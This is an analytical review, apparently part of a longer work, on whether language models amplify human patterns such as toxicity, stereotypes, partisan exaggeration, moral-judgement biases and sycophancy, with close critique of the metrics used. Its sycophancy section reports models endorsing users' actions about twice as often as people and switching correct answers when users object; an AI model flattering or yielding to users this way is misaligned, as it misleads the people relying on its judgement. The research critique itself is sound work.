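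A perfect imitator would have the same average loss on its own text as on human text, but in practice models drift from this as their outputs get longer. In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) found that GPT-2's loss corresponded to a choice among about 24 equally likely next words on human text and about 61 on its own long outputs. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, found the same drift in base models with up to 72 billion parameters. When these models continued Wikipedia passages and stories, the larger ones drifted about as fast as the smaller ones. At the rate of improvement that the researchers consider typical for such text, cutting the error to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data.

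This drift makes text less predictable as it goes on, so it is a poor explanation for an excess of stock phrases, which are predictable. Because errors build up as the model writes, a test of a base model comes much closer to the argument's conditions if it compares the next twenty words after a human passage rather than whole stories.

### Finding the premise that fails

Each proposed cause of amplification would make one of the premises false, and each implies a different result if researchers change one condition and keep the rest fixed.

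| Premise | Explanation that denies it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest loss requires equal probabilities | None, because it is a theorem | None needed |
| Training comes close to the minimum | Imperfect learning | Does the excess shrink with more training data? |
| Plain sampling draws the text | Decoding that favours probable text | Does the excess vanish under plain sampling? |
| No later training changes the probabilities | Preference training | Is the excess already present in the base model? |
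| Prompts resemble training contexts | Unfamiliar prompts | Does the excess vanish when passages from the corpus serve as prompts? |
| The reference comes from the same distribution as the training text | Training on text that models wrote | Does the excess grow over generations of models? |
| The same premise | A poorly chosen reference | Does the excess vanish with a matched reference? |

Taori and Hashimoto (2022) point out in *Data Feedback Loops* that always choosing the most probable answer can distort rates even if the model is accurate. The sampling test therefore isolates the effect of decoding.

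The kind of post-training matters for the base-model test. The argument still applies to supervised fine-tuning, which is also likelihood training, so if a phrase becomes more common at that stage, the people who wrote the examples may have used it more. Preference training, however, doesn't train the model to match human rates. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the model Mistral 7B. The base and fine-tuned versions gave answers in roughly the right proportions, but the version also trained with direct preference optimization was far off. OpenAI's own results for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show the same pattern on multiple-choice questions. The model's probabilities matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning but not afterwards. Both results concern correct answers, so they show that this kind of training can change rates, but not that it increases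 flattery or cliché.

Unfamiliar prompts are a problem because the training loss averages over contexts. If one context in 10,000 resembles a certain kind of request, an error of one nat on those requests adds only 0.0001 nats to the average. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, a question that is probably rare in training text and that some models get wrong. Using passages from the training corpus as prompts, as Seshadri and colleagues did with image captions, removes the difference between prompts and training text.

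These tests can still mislead when two premises fail together. A recent base model may have trained on web pages that other models wrote, so an excess in the base model doesn't by itself point to imperfect learning. Distortions can also cancel out. Cao and colleagues found that lower temperatures and instruction tuning both make text more predictable, which offsets the base model's drift, and that instruction tuning overshot in the largest models. Switching to plain sampling may therefore remove one distortion and expose another, and a match with the human rate doesn't show that all six premises hold.

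The argument does not predict that deployed assistants will match human rates, because two of its premises are false for them. Every deployed assistant has gone through post-training, and Cao and colleagues describe decoding rules that suppress improbable tokens as standard practice. The argument is still useful for separating causes, because it gives a baseline from which to measure each departure. Suppose that, on the same prompts, people take the user's side in 40% of answers, a base model does so in 42% under plain sampling, and the assistant made from it does so in 55% under plain sampling and 60% at its usual settings. Of the 20-point excess, 2 points were present before post-training, 13 arrived with it, and 5 come from decoding. This division depends somewhat on the order of the steps, since the usual settings might have added more or less than 5 points to the base model. Even so,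 a developer with these figures would look first at post-training.

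## Toxic language

In ordinary use, current assistants appear to produce toxic language less often than people do, though some exceed the human rate when the prompt contains a particular person's posts to imitate. Toxicity might still be easy to amplify, because insults and abuse are rare in most human writing, and getting the rate of a rare property wrong raises a model's loss very little. Early studies found toxic text following harmless openings about half the time, which seemed to confirm this, but much of that figure comes from how the researchers counted.

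### How classifiers score toxicity

A study may produce millions of outputs, too many for people to read, so researchers score them with a classifier. The usual choice is Google's Perspective API, a neural network trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. It defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) treats its score, between 0 and 1, as the probability that a text is toxic. On this reading, a score of 0.9 means the text is almost certainly toxic, though it may be only mildly rude. Studies usually pick a cut-off of 0.5 or 0.6 and report the share of texts above it. Some newer studies have language models rate the texts instead. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) has them rate the same reply with and without the comment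 it answers.

Perspective and similar classifiers overestimate toxicity in text that mentions a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man", and in African American English. In the web sentences that Gehman and colleagues collected, toxicity scores correlated with the likelihood that the text was in that dialect (0.16 and 0.21 for the two halves of each sentence). The classifiers make these errors partly because they rely heavily on swearwords and slurs. They are therefore also liable to flag an article that quotes an insult to condemn it, and to miss contempt expressed in polite words.

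These errors distort a comparison when their rates differ between human and model text. Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective against their own judgement and agreed with it on 88% of 100 web documents, but on only 80% of 100 outputs from GPT-2. Suppose that 2% of human texts and 2% of model texts are toxic, and that the classifier catches 80% of those. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the harmless human texts and 4% of the harmless model texts, it will flag 3.6% of all the human texts and 5.5% of all the model texts. The model would then appear about one and a half times as toxic as people, although the true rates are equal.

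### RealToxicityPrompts and the batch problem

To build their test, Gehman and colleagues scored sentences from a large collection of web pages for toxicity and took 25,000 from each quarter of the scale. They cut each sentence in half, which gave about 100,000 prompts of roughly 12 tokens, each paired with its author's own continuation. Five models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, then continued each prompt 25 times, for up to 20 tokens, using nucleus sampling with p = 0.9.

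The best-known result is the "toxicity probability", the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more. Depending on the model, it was 44% to 60% for non-toxic prompts and 82% to 90% for toxic ones, but only 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training collection were toxic, and 2.1% in an open copy of it. The difference looks like amplification by a factor of ten or more.

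They measure different things. If a single output is toxic with probability q, a batch of n independent outputs contains at least one toxic text with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Toxic share of single outputs | Batch of 10 | Batch of 20 | Batch of 25 | Batch of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 22% | 63% |
| 3% | 26% | 46% | 53% | 95% |
| 10% | 65% | 88% | 93% | almost 100% |

A model that exactly matched a human rate of 3% would have a toxicity probability of 53%, which is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic. Each web sentence has only one human-written continuation, so this probability has no human counterpart. It is still useful for estimating how likely a product that generates many texts is to produce at least one offensive one.

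The formula can also convert a batch rate into a rate for single outputs. With no prompt, 33% of GPT-2's batches contained a toxic text, which corresponds to 1.6% of single outputs. With non-toxic prompts, 48% of batches did, which would correspond to 2.6% if every prompt carried the same risk. But prompts differ, and the average is higher if the toxic outputs cluster on a few of them. In the extreme case, 48% of the prompts would always lead to toxic text and the rest never would, so the average would be 48%. The batch figure alone is only enough to place the average between 2.6% and 48%.

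Only 1.6% of GPT-2's outputs were toxic, compared with 4.3% of its training documents, but this does not show that the model is less toxic than its training data. The outputs were at most 20 tokens long, whereas a document can be toxic because of a few lines. Another of Gehman and colleagues' experiments suggests how much this matters. They trained GPT-2 further on documents that nearly all scored above 0.5, and 93% of its unprompted batches then contained a toxic text, which corresponds to only about 10% of single outputs.

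Differences in batch size can also distort comparisons between models. *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) uses batches of 20, so if 3% of single outputs were toxic, 46% of batches would contain at least one toxic output. Gehman and colleagues compared ways of making GPT-2 less toxic, but drew only 10 outputs per prompt for PPLM, a slow method that steers each token with a toxicity classifier. PPLM scored 17% on non-toxic prompts, while further training on non-toxic text scored 23% with batches of 25. If all prompts carried the same risk, those figures would correspond to 1.8% and 1.0% of single outputs, and the ranking would reverse.

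### Early comparisons with human text

Every prompt in RealToxicityPrompts has a human continuation, so the collection seems ideal for comparing models with people. *GLaM* (2021), the report on a Google language model, compares the model's continuations with the human ones at each level of prompt toxicity. The model generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts, sampling each token from the 40 most probable. As the prompts became more toxic, the model's continuations also became more toxic, while the human ones became slightly less so.

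That odd human pattern comes from the way Gehman and colleagues chose the sentences. Half of them had a toxicity score of 0.5 or more, although such sentences are rare on the web. The toxicity is usually in one half of the sentence, so if the first half of a toxic sentence is mild, the insult has to come in the second. Only about 22,000 of the 100,000 prompts were toxic themselves, so at least a third of the non-toxic prompts must begin toxic sentences. The human continuations are therefore far more toxic than what people usually write after such openings, and a model that scores below them may still exceed the natural rate. Length biases the comparison in the other direction, because GLaM's continuations could run to 100 tokens, which leaves more room for an insult than the human average of 12.

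*Scaling Language Models* (2021), the report on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, tests amplification more directly by comparing text that Gopher wrote without a prompt with its training data. Gopher's text was slightly less toxic, and larger versions of the model were no worse than smaller ones. This is close to what the argument about a perfect imitator predicts for a base model, though it leaves open whether toxicity builds up when models train repeatedly on model output. With prompts, larger models followed the prompt's toxicity more closely, an effect that levelled off at about 7 billion parameters. Better imitation would have this effect if writers who start a passage rudely tend to continue rudely.

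In *BOLD*, Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021) gave models the openings of 23,679 Wikipedia sentences about professions, gender, race, religion and political ideology, and compared what the models wrote next with the original sentences. Before scoring the texts, they replaced names and group labels with neutral placeholders so that the toxicity classifier would not react to identity terms. The classifier flagged fewer than 0.5% of the texts from any source, including Wikipedia, as toxic.

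Within that small share, GPT-2 was more toxic than Wikipedia. So was CTRL, a model that takes a code for the kind of text to write, when it was given codes for the style of two Reddit forums. With its Wikipedia code, CTRL was in the less toxic group, as was BERT, which was trained on Wikipedia and books. The excess therefore follows the training text. GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and an accurate imitation of those pages need not be as polite as an encyclopedia. The counts are also tiny, and on religion the two Reddit-style versions of CTRL produced one toxic text each for Islam, Christianity and atheism. The prompts matter as well. On the web prompts of Gehman and colleagues, the Wikipedia version of CTRL had a toxicity probability of 44%, not far below GPT-2's 48%.

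### Assistants and people on social media

These were all base models. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) measured the effects of post-training by giving the same prompts to base and instruction-trained versions of two small models.

| Model | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 20.3% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-trained | 2.6% | 62.8% |
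| Mistral 7B, base | 21.7% | 99.5% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-trained | 4.7% | 79.3% |

Preference training, where judges can mark down offensive answers, is a likely reason for this large drop. It is less clear what the percentages measure. Zhang and colleagues describe them as average toxicity scores, but the base Llama's 98.8% is higher than the 0.84 they give as its expected maximum score, and an average can't exceed the expected maximum. The percentages may be shares of prompts with a toxic output, in which case they have the same problem as the batch figures. The study also has no human reference, so it shows that post-training makes models less toxic, but not whether they end up less toxic than people.

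*Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo et al., 2025) compares replies that 1,186 X users wrote to political posts during the 2024 United States election with replies that six models wrote to the same posts in those users' place. About 5% of the human replies scored above 0.6 for toxicity on Perspective. When the prompt gave only the user's political leaning, just a small fraction of each model's replies were toxic. An accurate imitator with only that information should still average about 5%, so the models underproduced toxicity here.

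When the prompt contained the user's profile and 30 of their tweets, toxicity rose, and the Google models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3, exceeded the human rate of 5%. Nudo and colleagues also ranked each generated reply by toxicity against the 30 tweets in its prompt. Most models' replies tended to fall in the more toxic half, and the Google models' replies were often at least as toxic as the most toxic tweet. Another tweet drawn from the same pool would be that toxic only about 3% of the time (1 in 31). However, people may be ruder when they reply to a political post than in their other tweets, so it would be fairer to compare the models' replies with the rank of the user's real reply.

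In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell model replies from human ones. Nine open models, most of them small, wrote replies to messages on X, Bluesky and a Reddit politics forum. The toxicity score was among the most useful clues for almost all models on all three platforms. The paper's rankings of clues do not show whether the models scored higher or lower than people, but a press account quoted by the blogger Stephen Downes reports that they scored consistently lower. Base versions of Llama, Mistral and Apertus were the hardest to tell from humans. Adding examples of a user's writing and related posts made the models' replies harder to detect overall, but toxicity became a more important clue on X and Reddit, perhaps only because other clues, such as hashtags and emojis,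 had weakened.

One simulation goes against this pattern. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) compares a simulated technology forum with Voat, a defunct site modelled on Reddit. The average toxicity score was higher in the simulation (0.143 against 0.119). The simulated comments were milder than the real ones (0.161 against 0.189), but the posts that opened discussions scored nearly four times as high (0.116 against 0.031). People on Voat were rude mostly in the comments, while the simulated users spread their rudeness more evenly. The overall average therefore doesn't show that the simulation overused toxic language in posts and underused it in comments.

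On this evidence, an assistant given an ordinary request probably writes toxic text less often than people do on social media. The main exception is when the prompt supplies a person's own posts to imitate. None of these studies tested the leading assistants of late 2026. Political argument online is also ruder than most human writing, so a model could fall below 5% there and still exceed the human rate in, say, business letters. Classifier errors may also widen the measured gap. If people use more dialect and friendly swearing than assistants do, Perspective will overstate the human rate by more than the assistant rate.

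### Toxic text written on request

Models can also differ from people in how they insult, even when the instructions set how much they do it. In *So let's replace this phrase with insult...*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) took neutral sentences from ParaDetox, a collection that pairs toxic sentences with neutral versions, and asked models for toxic rewrites with added profanity. They had altered the models internally to stop them refusing. The human toxic sentences contained 390 different insults, while the models' rewrites contained between 293 and 367, or 6% to 25% fewer.

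Qwen3-32B also used one swearword disproportionately often. The word appears 15,413 times in its output and 2,678 times in the human data. The prompt asked for profanity, so that total is weak evidence of how often the model would swear unprompted, but the distribution is still informative. The word made up 56% of all uses of Qwen's five most common terms, compared with 42% for the human writers' most common term. For Llama 3 8B the share was 41%, so a smaller vocabulary of insults does not always come with heavier use of one of them.

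Decoding may account for some of the narrowing. Pletenev and colleagues chose min-p sampling to increase variety, but at their setting it discards every token less than a tenth as probable as the most probable one, which probably excludes some rare insults. The loss of variety also made the synthetic text worse training data. The researchers trained models to remove toxicity from text, using either the human or the synthetic sentences. The model trained on human examples left 34 different insults in the test sentences, and those trained on rewrites of the same collection left between 36 and 45.

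## Social stereotypes and errors of judgement

A stereotype links a group to a role, a trait or an opinion, and unlike toxicity, it can't be detected from a single text, only across many. Researchers make three separate claims about language models: they associate groups with roles more strongly than people do, they depict groups out of proportion to the population, and they make larger versions of human errors of judgement. The best evidence comes from studies of political opinions and yes-or-no moral questions, because people answered the same or similar questions. Much less evidence shows that models exaggerate the stereotypes in their own training text, and on some tests post-trained models lean away from them.

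### Occupations and pronouns

In the sentence "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late", either person could be late. In *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023) asked four models who was late. They wrote 15 sentences of this kind, each pairing a job that English speakers regard as typically male with one they regard as typically female. They swapped the jobs and the pronouns to make 60 versions, so a model that always picked the subject of the sentence, or the person more plausibly late, would show no link with gender.

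The models were 6.8 times more likely to choose the typically female job when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times more likely to choose the typically male job when it was "he". They noted the pronoun's ambiguity in only 5% of answers. When the sentence included names, as in "John, the nurse, phoned Mary, the doctor", the models chose the person whose name matched the pronoun in 97% to 99% of answers. The models could therefore treat the doctor as a woman, but relied on the stereotype when the sentence was ambiguous.

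Kotek and colleagues compared these choices with people's ratings of how male or female each job seems, and with United States employment statistics. For "he", the choices correlated more strongly with the ratings (rank correlation 0.67) than with the statistics (0.50). For "she", the two correlations were nearly equal (0.49 and 0.46). With "she", the models chose typically female jobs more often, and typically male jobs less often, than the researchers expected from the ratings and statistics. They concluded that the models amplify the bias in both sources.

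But neither reference shows how often a person would choose the nurse. Suppose that 90% of nurses and 40% of doctors are women, and that either person is equally likely to be late. Given the word "she", the probability that the nurse was late is then 69% (0.9 divided by 1.3), so the choice rate shouldn't be compared with the 90% share of women among nurses. A reader who has to name one person will be right most often by naming the nurse every time, so a 69% probability leads to a 100% choice rate. The models gave the same answer all three times to 90% of the questions, which suggests that they answered in roughly this way.

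People may also link pronouns to jobs by stereotype. Kotek and colleagues cite experiments in which readers slow down when a pronoun doesn't match the gender stereotype of a job. They found a strong association in the models, but people would have to answer the same 60 sentences before we could tell whether the human association is weaker.

### Characters in generated stories

In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) collected 500,000 short stories from five 2023 models, with 1,000 stories per model for each of 100 prompts. None of the prompts, which were typically for stories such as one about an American doctor working an overtime shift, mentioned race or gender. The researchers identified characters' gender by pronouns and titles, and estimated race from first names, mainly using Florida voter records in which people state their own race. Because 88% of the people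 named John in their name data are White, they counted each John as 0.88 of a White character.

They then divided each group's share of the characters by its share of the United States population. White characters had a median ratio of 1.25 to 1.34, depending on the kind of story. The ratios for racial minorities ran from 0.22 for Middle Eastern and North African characters in stories about work to 0.66 for Pacific Islanders. The voter records are 64% White, compared with 59% in the census, but this difference is too small to explain the result.

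Mode collapse may explain part of this underrepresentation. In about 75,000 stories about students, the name Sarah appears 11,699 times and Maria, the most common strongly Latina name, 550 times. A model that overuses a few common names will leave out smaller groups even if it has no other preference between them. Human authors given the same prompts might also overuse the name Sarah, so although the study shows that the models misrepresent American society, it doesn't show that they do so more than American writing does.

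The other half of the prompts gave one character more power than the other, for example by having a star student help a struggling one. Maria was the struggling student 13,580 times and the star 364 times, whereas Sarah was the star 10,925 times and the struggling student 5,939 times. This contrast doesn't depend on the census, because it compares two roles within the models' stories. Some of the ratios Shieh and colleagues report are above 1,000, but this happens when a group almost never appears in the stronger role. Ahmed, for instance, was a struggling student 134 times and never a star. Here too, the comparison lacks a set of human stories with the same two roles.

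The results for gender partly reversed the expected pattern. The ratios for men and women slightly favoured women, at 1.07, while non-binary characters appeared at a tenth of their share of the population. White girls and women were about four times as prominent among star students as among struggling ones. In stories about work, however, female characters more often had the weaker role. Neither a count of women nor the roles in school stories would have revealed this bias, and the school roles alone would have suggested one in women's favour. The slight excess of women fits Gadhia and colleagues' finding that each stage of post-training made OLMo 3 more likely to portray workers as female.

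### Political opinions

Many stereotypes start from a real difference between two groups and make it larger. Psychologists call the real difference the kernel of truth. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, express the exaggeration with a formula that is equivalent to

believed average = true average + γ × (true average − other group's true average)

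If γ is zero, the belief is accurate. If it is positive, the belief moves each group further from the other.

The researchers used a long-running American election survey in which people place themselves and each party on a scale. On health insurance, 1 stands for a government plan and 7 for private insurance.

| Source of the answers | Republican average | Democratic average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
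| Party supporters about themselves | 4.9 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Survey respondents about the parties | 5.13 | 2.88 | 2.25 |
| GPT-3.5 about the parties | 6.9 | 2.3 | 4.6 |

People's guesses about Republicans correspond to a γ of 0.13, and GPT-3.5's to 1.1. Across all ten topics, γ averaged 0.44 for people and between 0.59 and 1.66 for six models. γ varied so much between topics that the models with the lowest averages may not differ from people.

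One explanation for such errors in people is the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging a group by the traits that set it apart. Jeoung and colleagues give the example of red hair, which only about 10% of people of Irish descent have. It is at least five times as common among them as in the world at large, so it comes to mind easily and seems more common than it is. The measure of how strongly a trait a sets a group apart is a ratio:

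representativeness = P(a | group) / P(a | comparison group)

A language model without any such habit could still learn the same distortion from text. Commentators write mostly about the issues on which parties disagree, which is a form of reporting bias, so a model that imitated their writing perfectly might also place the parties too far apart.

The questions also differed, because supporters placed themselves while the respondents and the models placed "the Republican Party", whose leaders may hold firmer views than its voters. The respondents' guesses are therefore the fairer comparison, and GPT-3.5's gap is about twice theirs. Decoding is probably not the cause, since GPT-4's average errors hardly changed between temperatures of 0 and 2.

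Current models still exaggerate when they simulate individual voters. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real survey respondents and had the models answer in their place. The researchers divided each statistic for the simulated public by the human value.

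| Statistic (human value = 1) | Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4, three surveys | GPT-6.1-Sol, one survey |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the parties | 1.39 to 1.84 | 2.23 |
| Correlation between unrelated issues | 1.58 to 3.23 | 4.65 |
| Share of differences explained by party | 2.46 to 4.30 | 7.56 |
| Spread of opinion within a party | 0.56 to 0.91 | 0.41 |

Two separate human samples differed by less than 10% on the gap between the parties, so chance cannot explain these figures. Real voters often hold a mix of views, such as a conservative one on taxes and a liberal one on climate, while simulated voters mostly follow the party line. The simulated parties are further apart and more uniform than the real ones. This combination of amplification and mode collapse is close to caricature in the everyday sense.

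For the two open models, Bang and colleagues sampled each answer with the probability the model assigned it, so decoding rules did not cause the excess. Raising the temperature weakened the correlations between issues, but mainly by making the answers more random. With the temperature raised, Qwen's simulated voters were only 33% to 59% as consistent in their answers as people whom researchers had questioned twice, ten days apart.

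The prompt may contribute to the exaggeration, because people rarely describe someone as a strong Republican unless it matters to what follows, just as captions mention a mechanic's gender more often when she is a woman. A model that has learned this would treat the label as a cue for partisan opinions. The figures for GPT-6.1-Sol also warrant some caution. The model answered all the questions in one reply, which could make its answers more consistent with one another. The survey it was compared with comes from a study published in 2018, and party supporters' opinions may have diverged since then. But the two open models exaggerated the gap by 39% and 56% even when compared with a 2024 national survey.

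### Moral questions

Omission bias is people's tendency to judge harm they cause by acting as worse than equal harm they allow by doing nothing. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, tested whether language models show this bias more strongly than people do. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that their first experiment gave 13 moral dilemmas and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the good of a group to 285 Americans and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. In the dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than the people did.

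404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports answers to the questions about helping others, such as whether to leave a job you hate but that benefits many people. Human participants chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant leaving things as they were.

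The researchers found a second inconsistency by asking both whether someone should do something and whether they should not. A consistent respondent who answers yes to one question answers no to the other. In scenarios based on the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, the wording shifted people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points. It shifted the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points, mostly towards "no". Dolan reports that people showed no real omission bias or yes-no bias in these everyday scenarios. On such questions, the models' errors look more like their own than like enlarged human errors.

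A comparison of three versions of Llama 3.1 suggests that the biases come from post-training. The chat version had both biases, while the base model and a version trained on people's answers in psychology experiments had neither. However, the base model would also appear unbiased if its answers were close to random, so the result needs a check that it responded to the content of the dilemmas.

Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave models dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. The models mostly shared people's preferences, such as saving more lives, but tended to be more uncompromising. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' choices, and concluded that the earlier findings did not hold.

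*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these effects in ten recent models, using 1.35 million trials on 20 dilemmas. In an ordinary question, "no" is a verdict, a word and a position in the list of options. Huang varied all three independently and measured the bias from each on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering without reasoning first, had a total bias of −0.91 towards "no". The word accounted for −0.70 of this and the position for −0.21, and with neutral labels the model showed no clear preference for rejecting proposals. Reasoning before answering removed most of the effect. GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased in the ordinary test (−0.08), but with neutral labels it had a bias of 0.42 towards approving whatever the question proposed.

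When the models stated their decisions in free text, the decisions agreed well with their separate ratings of each option (median correlation 0.87). A user who demands a yes or no is therefore more exposed to this bias than one who asks for advice in ordinary conversation. The experiment doesn't settle whether free text also removes omission bias. It shows that the yes-no bias persists in newer models, but not how far it exceeds people's, because the experiment has no human comparison of its own.

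### Amplifiers or mirrors

In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue that language models amplify human bias, that many biases grow with each generation of models, and that people who work with a biased model tend to adopt its preferences. If they are right, cleaner training data alone would not solve the problem.

Their central claim is that effects in model output typically exceed those in "the training data and the humans who produced it". These are two different references, and the five studies they cite for the claim rely mainly on the human one or on population figures:

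- Cheung and colleagues compared models with participants who answered the same questions.
- Hofmann and colleagues found that models associate African American English with lower-status jobs and harsher sentences. They compared the underlying stereotypes with those that people had expressed in psychological studies.
- Two studies led by Lehr looked for effects already known from experiments on people, namely cognitive dissonance and judging character from faces.
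- Bianchi and colleagues compared the output of image generators with United States employment statistics.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues point out that nearly all the studies they review came from outside researchers who had no access to training data. The studies can therefore show that models express more bias than people do when researchers ask them, but not that models express more bias than the human text they were trained on. This matters most for prejudice, which people may hide in a survey and express freely on an anonymous forum. For image generators, however, Seshadri and colleagues compared output with training data, and most of the apparent amplification disappeared once the captions matched the prompts.

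Biases that could not have come from the training data are stronger evidence that models do more than mirror human text. Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which models chose between equally good candidates from invented groups. No text about the groups existed, yet the models came to favour some groups over others. The experiment shows that a model can develop a prejudice during a task, but not that it amplifies the prejudices it learned from people, because these new biases had no human base rate to amplify.

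Thaler and colleagues' comparison of OLMo with its training corpus offers some support for both sides. The base model seemed to exaggerate the corpus's male skew in most sectors, while post-training mostly raised the share of women above that in the corpus.

Direct and indirect tests of prejudice can also give opposite results. Marin-Llobet and colleagues accept that current models often pass direct tests easily, and that the same models that judged speakers of African American English harshly described African Americans positively when asked about them. They argue that post-training teaches a model the unbiased answer but leaves the association in place. Xu, Zhu and Yan tested nine models on ethical dilemmas involving attributes such as race and gender, and found that open models preferred marginalised groups more strongly than closed ones did. This is evidence of a reversed preference,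 but its size cannot be compared with people's without human answers to the same dilemmas.

In *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) warn against treating a low bias score as a sign of good judgement.

Newer models are worse for some biases but not for others. GPT-6.1-Sol exaggerated party differences more than the two smaller models that Bang and colleagues tested, but all three were recent, so this is weak evidence of change over time. In the election-survey test, GPT-4 exaggerated about half as much as the older GPT-3.5, with an average γ of 0.89 compared with 1.66. Huang found that neither a model's release date nor its size predicted its pattern of yes-no bias.

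## Sycophancy

Sycophancy means agreeing with, flattering or siding with a user more than the facts or merits warrant. It counts as amplification only if people in the same position would do it less. Researchers have human answers to compare with for only one form of sycophancy, endorsing what the user has done or plans to do. Models do this far more often than strangers on internet forums, but nobody has shown how they compare with a friend or a paid adviser.

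### Forms of sycophancy

A model may give up a correct answer when the user objects. Researchers test this by asking a factual question, then replying "Are you sure?" or suggesting a wrong answer. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, cite an earlier benchmark, SycEval, in which models switched to the user's answer 58.2% of the time. A model may also echo the user's opinions, for example by giving a more conservative answer to a user who claims to be conservative. Klem and Peters cite results in which some models matched the user's views in more than 90% of cases.

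Neither test has a human base rate. They compare the model's answer with the correct answer, its own earlier answer, or its answer to a user with different views. People also back down when challenged, so a switching rate of 58% could be above or below the human rate.

Unlike other forms of sycophancy, endorsing the user's conduct can be compared with a human rate, because forums and advice columns contain people's answers to the same questions. A model can also show much of one form and little of another. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the most sycophantic model on SycEval and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, a benchmark of how models treat people who ask for personal advice.

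### How often models endorse the user

Cheng and colleagues gave eleven models 3,027 advice questions that people had already answered. GPT-4o classified each human and model reply as explicitly endorsing the user's action, explicitly rejecting it, implicitly endorsing it or staying neutral. Human annotators could not reliably tell the last two categories apart, so the researchers excluded both. The endorsement rate is the share of the remaining replies that endorsed the action.

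Accounts of the study differ on whether the models endorsed users 49% or 49 percentage points more often than people did. The paper uses the phrase "49% more often", but its figures are differences in percentage points. For advice questions, a table in the preprint by Cheng and colleagues puts the human rate at 39.1% and the models' rates between 77% and 94%, with an average of 87.4%. The models therefore endorsed the user 48 percentage points more often than people, or 2.2 times as often. A rate 49% above the human one would be only 58%. The figure of 49 appears to be the average of this 48-point gap and the models' scores of 51% and 47% on two other sets of prompts.

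The same table shows what happens when the unclear replies are counted too.

| Replies to advice questions | Endorsed the action | Rejected it | Took no explicit position |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12% | 19% | 68% |
| Average of eleven models | 25% | 3% | 72% |

The models endorsed the user twice as often as people did, but rejected the user's action only about a sixth as often. Their high endorsement rate is therefore due more to a lack of criticism than to extra approval. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B explicitly endorsed users about as often as people did, but their endorsement rates were still 77% and 83% because they rarely objected.

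One of the other sets contains 2,000 Reddit posts by people the forum had judged to be at fault. The models judged 51% of them not to be at fault, and random guessing would give 50%. Because the set includes no posts by people the forum had cleared, every mistake favours the user. The result therefore shows that the models often disagree with the forum, but not that they are biased towards the user.

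The last set has 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as adding a former supervisor's signature to a document. The models endorsed 47% of the statements on which they took an explicit position, but there are no human answers for comparison. This percentage can also mislead because it excludes the statements on which a model took no explicit position. GPT-5 endorsed 57% by this measure, but it took no explicit position on 92% of the statements, so it explicitly endorsed only about 4% of the full set.

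### The ELEPHANT benchmark

An earlier study by the same group, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), does test whether models favour the user. It introduced ELEPHANT and used it to test eight models. Its Reddit set has 2,000 posters whom the forum blamed and 2,000 whom it cleared. When the models had to give a one-word verdict, they cleared 44% of the blamed posters and blamed 25% of the cleared ones. Overall they cleared about 60% of posters, compared with the forum's 50%, so they did favour the user, but by much less than the 51% figure might suggest.

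Rates varied widely between models. GPT-4o cleared nearly three quarters of all posters, while Gemini 1.5 Flash cleared just over a third, which made it harsher than the forum. The models' verdicts also varied with the gender of the partner mentioned. Models were more likely than average to wrongly clear posters who mentioned a husband or boyfriend, and more likely to correctly blame those who mentioned a wife or girlfriend. This reportedly exaggerates a pattern in the forum's own verdicts.

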